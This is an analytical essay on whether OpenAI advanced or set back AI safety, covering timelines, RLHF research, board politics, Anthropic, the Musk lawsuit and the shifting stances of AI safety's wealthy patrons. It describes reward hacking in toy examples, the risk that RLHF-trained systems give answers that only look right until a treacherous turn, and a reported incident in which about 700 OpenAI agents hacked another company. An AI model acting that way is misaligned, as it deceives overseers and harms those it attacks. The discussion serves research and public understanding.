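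Whether OpenAI brought AGI closer depends on what limits AI progress. If the price of computing alone determines when AGI arrives, OpenAI's early models let people see what was coming without changing the date. If AGI depends on new ideas, finding them early brings it closer. The LessWrong commenter who estimated three to seven years drew this distinction and thought new ideas mattered more.

However, OpenAI also increased the supply of computing power while using up what was available, because ChatGPT's success gave companies a reason to spend far more on chips. This weakens the argument considerably, though a later breakthrough might have set off the same spending.

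*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a story on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagines how waiting might go wrong. In a world without OpenAI, DeepMind or any concern about AI risk, cloud companies sell language models as dull office software, and most people first hear of them in 2025. By then, training a model as large as GPT-4 costs a few million dollars, while the real GPT-4 cost a hundred million or more. When companies finally discover the value of larger models, in about 2027, progress is much faster than in our world and nobody has prepared for it. The author says the story is not evidence. It is also a poor guide to a world that lacked only OpenAI, because it removes DeepMind and every safety researcher too.

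Another reply is that safety research from before language models existed was not worth much. Much of it assumed that an advanced AI would behave like a conventional program with a fixed goal, and some LessWrong readers thought language models had shown this to be wrong. In their view, the time that matters runs from the first systems worth studying to AGI. The dates below are invented.

| | Language models worth studying | AGI | Years of useful research |
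|---|---|---|---|
| With OpenAI | 2020 | 2032 | 12 |
| Without it, if both come three years later | 2023 | 2035 | 12 |
| Without it, if only language models come later | 2023 | 2032 | 9 |
| Without it, if AGI comes six years later | 2023 | 2038 | 15 |

OpenAI makes no difference in the second row, adds three years of useful research in the third and takes away three in the last. The LessWrong commenter who had estimated three to seven years accepted this framing, but suspected that language models would come a fairly predictable time before AGI in any case, as in the second row.

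The value of an extra year also changes over time. One safety researcher told Alexander that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. Others said existing systems already gave them plenty to work on. If they were right, bringing GPT-3 forward, which was OpenAI's larger effect on timing, may have done little harm or even helped, while the hurry after ChatGPT took away time that researchers could have used.

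Some people accept that the time just before AI becomes dangerous is the most valuable, and conclude that a careful laboratory should hurry now to build a lead that it can use for safety work then. OpenAI's charter makes a related promise to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, typically once that project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Alexander asked who would decide when a project had met that condition. He also doubted that any laboratory could build such a lead, because Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's.

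By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was hoping the industry would slow down, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. At the same time, OpenAI published an account of how it was using AI to speed up its research. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that such calls came from the people with "the strongest incentives to keep the race going". It also cited a critic, the New York politician Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

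## What safety research gained from OpenAI and the people who passed through it

OpenAI may have shortened the time left for safety research, but it may also have helped researchers use that time better. Its defenders point to its early work on controlling AI systems, the outsiders worried about AI risk who joined its board, the people who left to found Anthropic, and the public attention ChatGPT brought. OpenAI deserves credit for these only to the extent that they would otherwise have come much later or not at all.

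### Concrete problems

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that researchers could start experimenting on at once. They illustrated each with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- **Reward hacking:** the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
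- **Scalable oversight:** the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- **Safe exploration:** while trying out ways to mop, the robot puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Distributional shift:** habits that the robot learned in an office are dangerous in a factory.

The obvious fixes tend to fail. If the designer penalised the robot for any change to its surroundings, the robot would try to stop people from making changes too. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but for a robot carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be the most harmful choice.

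Amodei and colleagues thought people could discuss such accidents without bringing in superintelligence, which often made the discussion needlessly speculative. Their paper was a good answer to Andrew Ng, who had said he didn't know how to work productively on evil machines. It also dealt with modern machine learning, unlike most of the projects that Musk's grants funded.

OpenAI deserves little of the credit for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Three of the six authors worked at Google Brain, and only John Schulman listed OpenAI as his employer. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, did a small part of his work as a contractor, some of it at OpenAI, but he also had one of the FLI grants. The paper would very probably have appeared without OpenAI, and it is better evidence that Musk's grants did some good than that OpenAI did.

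### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI contributed much more to a paper published a year later. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, for example, but most people can tell which of two attempts looks better. The method repeats three steps:

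1. The system acts in a game or simulation, at first without any skill.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour people pick, and the system trains to raise its predicted score.

The predictor treats each choice as a matter of probability. If it gives clip A a total score of $R_A$ and clip B a total score of $R_B$, then it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

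$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the person picks A is about 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers the scores for behaviour like A's and raises them for behaviour like B's.

The predictor can score the system's behaviour without a person watching, so people had to judge less than 1% of what the system did. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. For an Atari game, about five hours of human judgments would have cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

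The method was less reliable on Atari games. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. This was a harmless case of reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback throughout training.

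Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI by then, and Jan Leike, Shane Legg and a third co-author were at DeepMind. The two laboratories were therefore cooperating on safety eighteen months after OpenAI's launch, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's claim that the launch had destroyed the spirit of cooperation.

DeepMind's part in the work also suggests that something similar would have appeared without OpenAI, probably within a year or two. Christiano had first written about the approach in 2015. The next step, applying the method to language models, depended more on OpenAI. A team there led by Geoffrey Irving began this work in 2018 and finished its first project in 2019. DeepMind's leaders doubted at the time that language models would lead to much.

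### Safety or sales?

The method became known as RLHF, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. Some people in AI safety think it helped sales more than safety. It made language models more pleasant to use, which brought in money for building larger ones, but it did not solve the problem Bostrom had described. Because people can reward only what they can judge, a system more capable than its raters might learn to give answers that only look right. A system planning a treacherous turn would get excellent ratings until it acted. RLHF could also hide warning signs, because people have less reason to worry about a model that has stopped giving alarming answers.

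Christiano agrees that simple versions of RLHF may fail on very capable systems. But he argues that someone had to make it work before anyone could study how it fails, and he recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train systems on expensive human judgments. Several more ambitious proposals build on RLHF, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Christiano also thinks RLHF added little to ChatGPT's appeal, because training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

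A critic replied that defenders of RLHF made inconsistent assumptions about what would have happened without their work. They said others would have developed the method anyway when discussing its harm, but claimed to have made a difference when discussing its benefit. If others would have developed it two years later, OpenAI's work brought both the harm and the benefit forward by two years.

Christiano answered that somebody was bound to do the work and that doing it early was still valuable. Both can be true if the extra years helped researchers more than they helped companies. In 2017 they probably did, since OpenAI had no chatbot to sell. By 2022 the same work was improving a product that set off a rush of investment, so the case for the early experiments is much stronger than the case for the later ones.

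### The $30 million board seat

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a larger arrangement. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it saw fit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Under the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance.

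Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on safety. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear remaining disagreement.

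It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. These ties probably made it easier for him to learn what was going on at OpenAI and harder for him to judge it impartially.

According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was gaining approval more than money, because the grant marked it as a serious safety organisation. That approval may well have encouraged people worried about AI to work there. But the money mattered too, since $30 million is more than a fifth of all the donations OpenAI's non-profit later reported.

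OpenAI already existed, so the grant can't have caused its founding. A commenter who had reviewed the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money and set up its for-profit company sooner. If so, the grant kept it a pure charity for a little longer. Others suspected the money simply helped OpenAI build AI faster.

Karnofsky's influence on the board is harder to establish. The same commenter said he had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. That is plausible, but board discussions are private, and no published decision can be traced to him.

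Karnofsky stepped down in 2021, after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, whom he had managed at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him, according to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*. When OpenAI (2021) announced her appointment that September, Brockman praised her "deep thinking around the long-term risks and effects of AI".

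### The attempt to remove Altman

Two years later Toner was one of the directors who dismissed Altman. She testified that the board was responding to "a pattern of behavior" in his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than to any single event (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, 2026). Sutskever, who was also on the board, had written a memo accusing him of a "consistent pattern of lying". Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman told the jury that he was honest and trustworthy.

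This testimony was about trust more than any particular dangerous system. But the directors did not run the company, so they could protect safety only if its chief executive told them what was happening. Tasha McCauley, another director, said they had "real doubts" about whether they could believe him, according to the trial report in Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

Altman was back within five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year. He still signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he feared the company would otherwise be destroyed.

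Open Philanthropy's partnership therefore gave people worried about AI risk a voice at OpenAI for more than six years, and eventually a part in its board's most important decision. But the directors' legal power had little force once the staff threatened to leave, and they lost their seats for using it.

### Anthropic

The dispute had a precedent. According to three people familiar with the events, cited in a November 2023 press report that Willison quotes, the researchers who founded Anthropic had first asked OpenAI's board to push Altman out, and left when that failed.

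People who count Anthropic as a gain for safety can point out that it had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out and did not release it, and that it refused the Pentagon's terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. Chris Olah, a lead author of *Concrete Problems*, helped found the company and became a leading figure in the study of what happens inside neural networks.

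Much of that research might have happened anyway. Amodei and Olah were both at Google Brain in 2016, and Google could have kept funding their work. But they would have been much less likely to have their own company. They could raise the money for one partly because several of the founders had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. At Google, they might have been like the DeepMind researcher who opposed a military contract and could only petition his managers.

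But Anthropic is also another laboratory in the race, and a false rumour about its plans led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner. By May 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI were all preparing to sell shares to the public, which will give each more investors to satisfy.

A company's refusals matter to governments and rivals only if its models are among the best, so Anthropic's founders can't easily have the benefit without the downside. Whether Anthropic is a gain for safety on balance depends largely on whether other companies follow its example. OpenAI and xAI did not when they accepted the Pentagon's terms, which Anthropic had refused. Even if Anthropic has been good for safety, OpenAI gets credit only in an odd sense, since Anthropic's founders left because they were unhappy with how OpenAI was run.

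### Did ChatGPT wake people up?

The 2023 argument that OpenAI had on balance reduced AI risk relied mainly on the fact that ChatGPT had given people a real system to discuss. Public discussion of the risk did become much more serious that year.

Readers on LessWrong replied to this argument that the good consequences of ChatGPT might have happened without it. One thought Google would probably have released a similar chatbot about six months later. In that case, people might have had the same shock at about the same stage of AI's development, so OpenAI would have made the warning come earlier without giving anyone more time to act on it. Without ChatGPT, the race that followed it might also have started later.

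Another reader added that OpenAI had released its models out of self-interest, as almost any company with such a product would have. The reader argued that OpenAI should not be thanked for revealing a danger it had helped create.

The best answer to these objections is that ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 came out within four months of one another. If companies had instead released slightly better systems every year or so, people might have got used to each one and never become alarmed. This is possible, and the reader who suggested it had just argued that Google was only about six months behind. But if so, the public noticed because the companies were hurrying, and the benefit came with the same race that critics blame on OpenAI. OpenAI probably still raised awareness somewhat, though likely by drawing attention to the risk months earlier than it would otherwise have come.

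### OpenAI's safety work since 2023

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In 2023 the company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the amount was fixed while OpenAI's supply could grow. If that supply quadrupled every year, the promised amount would be about 0.3% of it three years later.

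Leike, who co-led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reports him saying it had become clear that management did not intend to give the team the resources it had promised. OpenAI broke up the team that year, and another that studied how to prepare for AGI. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the second team, testified that its members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her continue the work and left. She also said the company had come to focus more on products and less on research. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, but her account is consistent with Leike's, which he gave before Musk filed the lawsuit.

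OpenAI has meanwhile put more safety specialists on its board. In August 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies how to make AI models robust (OpenAI, 2024). He now chairs its safety and security committee. A committee can question a release or demand more testing, but it can't replace a large research team. Kolter's committee also didn't prevent about 700 of OpenAI's agents from hacking into another company in summer 2026.

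Christiano returned to OpenAI as a director in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). He had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and then advised the American government's centre for AI standards. He will sit on Kolter's committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Axios describes him as joining the boards of both the non-profit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, says he will only observe the company's board, without a vote.

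## Did the wealthy patrons stay with the cause?

Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz paid for much of the early work on AI safety, and Altman helped make the subject respectable. The field had so few backers that it would be in trouble if they left. By the end of 2026 Musk and Altman each headed a company that built frontier AI, and Thiel was openly hostile to people he had once funded.

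A patron who drifts away may have stopped believing that AI is dangerous. Or he may still believe it but have changed his method, for example by building AI himself instead of paying others to make it safe. Or he may now have a conflict of interest, because he would lose money or power by acting on his belief. These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside, but the difference matters to anyone who hopes to win him back.

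### The struggle for control of OpenAI

According to a message from Brockman in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk had said by July 2017 that a non-profit was definitely the right form for OpenAI early on but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed, but it was harder to settle who would control the company that replaced the non-profit.

On 28 August Shivon Zilis, Musk's adviser, sent him the questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to settle. She thought they would let him have nearly full control for two or three years if he spent five to ten hours a week on the company. They insisted on a binding guarantee that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was "very annoying" and that Brockman and Sutskever should start a company.

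In a detailed offer on 13 September, Musk proposed to appoint four directors and have the other three founders fill three seats, so he would "unequivocally have initial control". The board would then grow to perhaps 16 members, reducing his share of the votes from 57% to 25%. But nobody could join unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's appointees could have kept the board small and preserved his majority. He may well have meant to let the board grow, since he also wrote that if everyone else they had invited was against them, "we should probably lose".

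In their 20 September email warning of an "AGI dictatorship", Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that he claimed not to want control of the final AGI but had shown in the talks that absolute control was extremely important to him. Musk had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that a threat to resign would no longer restrain him once the company was on track to AGI, because the company would then matter much more than any individual. DeepMind's founders were learning something similar from Google at about the same time.

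The two men also told Altman that they didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive, and that his stated reasons had changed. They asked him whether AGI was "truly" his "primary motivation". They admitted that they had let the prospect of making money within two or three years influence their own decisions.

Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, but within about six months he was working out how to offer investors a capped return.

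According to Zilis, Altman said that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy was annoyed by the for-profit plan and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a charity. Altman had mentioned $100 million, but Open Philanthropy never gave OpenAI anything close to that.

In January 2018 OpenAI considered raising money by selling a digital currency. Some of its safety staff were worried, and Musk refused to support the idea because he thought it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. He wrote that OpenAI was on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". He preferred Karpathy's proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the profits from self-driving cars to pay for AI research. The other founders turned this down. Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out the previous September that Tesla had a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which did not fit OpenAI's mission. Musk left the board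 in February.

None of this suggests Musk had stopped fearing AI, but his method had changed a great deal. In 2015 he helped start a charity so that no one person would control AI, and less than two years later he wanted to control it himself, at least at first.

### From critic to competitor

On 26 December 2018, Musk put the chance of OpenAI being relevant to DeepMind and Google without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." He thought it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. The following March, Altman sent him a draft announcement of the capped-profit company. Musk's only reply on record came five days later, when he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the company.

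Musk's objections grew as OpenAI became more successful. In September 2020 he said publicly that Microsoft had captured the company, according to Infobae's *Musk retira demanda contra Apple por ChatGPT, pero sigue contra OpenAI* (2026). In October 2022, after learning that investors valued OpenAI at $20 billion, he texted Altman that this was "a bait and switch". Envy could explain the timing, but OpenAI had also begun selling access to its models by then, which gave him more to object to.

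In March 2023 Musk founded xAI and signed an open letter from FLI asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A pause would not have slowed xAI, which had no model yet, and would have given it time to hire people and buy computers while OpenAI paused. Few signatories stood to gain as much, though Musk had wanted governments to restrain AI since 2014 and might have signed the letter anyway.

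Elon Musk told the jury in 2026 that the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, according to Axios. He later acknowledged that his own company, xAI, was for-profit, which makes it dangerous by the standard he asked the court to apply to OpenAI.

Musk's AI company has since become more commercial. In February 2026 SpaceX took it over in a deal that valued the two businesses together at roughly $1.25 trillion, and in June SpaceX sold shares to the public (Asianet Newsable, *Elon Musk Drops Apple From AI Antitrust Suit, Keeps Aiming At OpenAI*). That August, Musk argued that his company needed to build powerful AI before others did (Landymore, 2026, *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*), much as OpenAI's founders had argued about Google.

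Musk's stated belief in the danger has not weakened. He testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome", and he has put the chance that AI kills everyone at 10–20%, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. A person can sincerely hold that view and still build AI if he thinks somebody will build it anyway and trusts himself most. But the belief then does little to restrain him, because he can treat every sign of danger as another reason to hurry.

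### The lawsuit

Musk first sued OpenAI in March 2024, and in August he filed the case that went to trial. He asked for damages to go to charity rather than to himself, which fits his claim to be defending OpenAI's mission. But he also asked the court to remove Altman and undo the for-profit structure, which would have severely weakened xAI's main competitor. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

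The jury did not have to choose between these accounts. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary, explains that the verdict form began with the question of whether Musk had sued too late. Jurors who answered yes were to skip the questions about whether OpenAI had broken its charitable promises. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, all nine answered yes, and the judge adopted their finding.

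Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The cut-off dates fell between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jury found that any harm to him had occurred earlier (IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*). Musk said he had understood only in 2023 how far OpenAI had moved from its purpose. That is hard to accept in full, because Altman had emailed him the plan for a for-profit company in March 2019. Musk could still argue that the capped-profit arrangement of 2019 was tolerable but later changes were not.

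So no court has decided whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal. The judge suggested that he would struggle, because when the time limit ran out was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

Musk would normally have to wait to appeal, because his antitrust claims in the same case are unresolved. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment so that he could appeal at once. As of August, according to Mondaq, the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Reports of an appeal already under way concern a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing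 trade secrets by hiring xAI's staff. A third dispute, over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones, goes to trial in Texas in March 2027.

### Altman's changes of position

Altman's view of the danger seems to have changed less than his proposals for dealing with it. He called for a new regulator in 2015 and again before the US Senate in May 2023. That month he also signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a model would be disastrous. By then he led the best-known AI company in the world, and any effective rule would have slowed it down.

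Sam Altman defended his choices in 2022 when he replied to Musk's "bait and switch" text. He wrote that OpenAI had seen "no alternative" to changing its structure because of the capital it needed. The cap on investors' profits, he argued, preserved a way to give AGI to humanity, and the board could cancel all equity if safety required it. He added that he owned no equity himself.

The first part of this defence has some support, since OpenAI's donations in 2018 fell far short of what large models cost. Later events weakened the rest. OpenAI replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares in 2025, and after the board used its power to dismiss Altman in 2023, three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Altman's lack of shares removed one obvious motive for putting growth first, but not the ambition that had already puzzled Sutskever and Brockman in 2017.

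Altman thinks it was Musk who left the cause. "I felt like he had abandoned us," he testified, adding that Musk had not kept his promises and had jeopardised the mission (OPB). This complaint has some merit, since Musk stopped paying during a quarrel about control, when OpenAI had few other donors, and his departure made it more dependent on investors. But Altman's later decisions took OpenAI much further from its original plan than the missing money alone required.

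### Thiel's reversal

Thiel gave Yudkowsky's institute more than $1 million and was among OpenAI's first funders. By 2023 he saw the people he had supported as a threat. That November, shortly before the board dismissed Altman, Thiel warned him over dinner that Yudkowsky had won over much of OpenAI's staff, according to Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey.

Thiel explained his reasons in a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of The New York Times. He thinks technology has progressed too slowly for decades, and he would rather try AI than accept stagnation. He also fears a world government more than the dangers it would be meant to prevent. He thinks people who are frightened enough of catastrophe will accept such a government, and that it could become a tyranny nobody could escape. He puts this in Christian terms, suggesting that the Antichrist would come to power by talking constantly about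 existential risk. In private lectures that autumn, he gave Yudkowsky as an example of the kind of person he meant, according to recordings reported by The Washington Post.

His argument has some force against a worldwide ban on advanced AI, because somebody would have to enforce it on countries that refused. But countries have limited nuclear weapons by treaty without creating a world state. The argument is much weaker against the research he once paid for, since studying how to control a machine requires no new government.

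Thiel has business reasons to oppose restrictions, since he co-founded and chairs Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and armed forces. But he was complaining about stagnation long before AI became so profitable, so his interests probably don't explain his view. It is also unclear how much he ever feared AI. He may have funded Yudkowsky without sharing his fears, because he liked ambitious people with unusual ideas about the future, and then lost sympathy when they began asking for technology to stop.

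### Tallinn and Moskovitz

Tallinn has changed the least. He has given tens of millions of dollars to work on catastrophic risks, much of it through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and he signed the 2023 pause letter. But he has also invested in laboratories he feared. He backed DeepMind early, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million.

The case for such investments is that they let a worried investor talk to the people building AI and fill a place that might otherwise go to someone who doesn't care about safety. Tallinn has since expressed doubts, telling the news site Semafor in 2023 that he valued Anthropic's concern for safety but wasn't sure that it, or anyone, should be working on something so dangerous.

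Whether Tallinn's money did harm depends on whether someone else would have invested in his place. Anthropic's founders had built GPT-3, so they could probably have found another lead investor. In that case, his stake gave him some access without adding much to the race. If few others would have backed them that early, he helped to create a competitor and bears more responsibility for what his money funded.

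Moskovitz was on Altman's first list of governors for OpenAI, but he became important as a donor. Good Ventures, the foundation he runs with his wife, Cari Tuna, has supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) distributes. He has kept funding AI safety, giving far more than Musk's $10 million. He also invested in Anthropic's first round and reportedly later moved the holding into a non-profit vehicle, which would reduce his personal financial interest in the company's success.

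Moskovitz was still worried about AI in 2024, but he had changed his mind about which groups he wanted to support. That year his foundation, Good Ventures, withdrew from several causes, and Lightcone Infrastructure, the group that runs LessWrong, lost a major funder. Groups that had relied on him had to find money elsewhere.

### September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He did not ask them to stop. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff.

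Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms (Zee News' *It can take over the internet*). Altman had already said in late July that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, so he was not simply following a rival's lead (AFP's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman say they agree with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

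President Trump rejected the idea almost immediately. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, wrote on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had defended it since, and that Musk had given up nothing by saying his three words. A few days' silence is weak evidence about Altman, who had made a promise that people could check, but Grech's criticism is fairer to Musk, who had promised nothing.

Altman also told Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and he ruled out listing OpenAI on the stock market that year. Altman may have given up little, because OpenAI's finance chief had told employees a month earlier that a listing could come as early as 2027 (IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*). Giving up an imminent listing would have been stronger evidence of commitment.

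Musk has business reasons both to oppose and to support an AI slowdown. Under an agreement from May 2026, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and it provided about 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. At that rate, Anthropic pays SpaceX slightly more in a day than Musk gave OpenAI in total. A slowdown might reduce his biggest customer's need for computing power, but it would also help his own models catch up. He knew they were behind. In August he had renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to New York Times reporting cited in IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*.

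His later actions suggest that his endorsement changed little. On 18 November he said that Anthropic wanted much more of SpaceX's computing capacity, perhaps another 10 gigawatts. Some of that would run existing models rather than train new ones, but he presented it as good news, which someone intent on slowing AI would be unlikely to do. SpaceX was also training its next model, Grok-5.

Neither Altman nor Musk had ever renounced his earlier belief. Altman did partly return to an earlier method, since resident evaluators would do some of the work he had wanted regulators to do in 2015, though without a government's authority. In his post, Musk endorsed other people's restraint.

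A real slowdown would also need the companies to trust one another. In August OpenAI moved to cut off a SpaceX-owned coding tool from its models because it wasn't confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. In December they reached a new agreement with stronger protections on how SpaceX could use the models (*OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026)). So bitter rivals can agree on rules when both gain from the deal, but agreeing to slow down is harder because each would lose sales if the other cheated.

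### Depending on patrons

| | Early support | Belief that AI is dangerous | Method | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Safety grants; OpenAI | Apparently unchanged | From funding a charity to running a for-profit rival | SpaceX builds AI and rents computers to Anthropic |
| Altman | Public warnings; OpenAI | Apparently unchanged | From seeking regulation to building AI, with a partial return to outside checks | Heads OpenAI |
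| Thiel | Yudkowsky's institute; DeepMind; OpenAI | Never clear; now fears the remedies more | From funding safety advocates to opposing them | Chairs Palantir |
| Tallinn | Yudkowsky's institute; FLI | Unchanged | Still a donor; doubts about investing in laboratories | Invested in DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Moskovitz | Open Philanthropy's grants | Apparently unchanged | Still a donor, to a narrower set of groups | Invested in Anthropic; reportedly gave up the personal stake |

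Only Thiel turned against the cause, and he may never have shared its central fear. Musk and Altman kept saying that AI could kill everyone while they built it, so loss of belief was not the main problem. To judge whether a patron will stay, an organisation should therefore look less at how worried he sounds than at what he would lose by acting on the worry.

Money that a patron has already handed over, with the decisions left to others, protects researchers from his changes of mind, though a patron who wants control has less reason to give generously this way. Musk let FLI's reviewers choose the safety projects, and FLI kept funding them after his attention had moved to OpenAI. OpenAI relied on quarterly payments from Musk, who sat on its board and could stop them when he lost an argument.

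Tallinn and Moskovitz, who stayed, gave money to other people's projects and never ran an AI laboratory. They may have stayed because this left them with less to lose from caution. But their attitudes may have come first, if they were content to give money and only men who badly wanted to build AGI were ever going to start laboratories.

Five people are too few to settle whether wealthy patrons stayed with the cause. They are on the list because they became famous for what they gave, said or built, so it leaves out donors who gave quietly and technologists who worried but did nothing. It also leaves out later patrons such as Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation promised more than $100 million in grants in 2022, some of it for AI safety. The foundation collapsed that November with his cryptocurrency exchange, though what he said about AI had not changed.

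There is also no comparison group, such as a safety field funded by governments or thousands of small donors. Many of the same people might have left that field to build AI too, because the technology's enormous value may have attracted salaried researchers as well as billionaires. Amodei, for example, was not rich when he helped choose Musk's safety grants in 2015, and he also went on to run a company that builds frontier AI.
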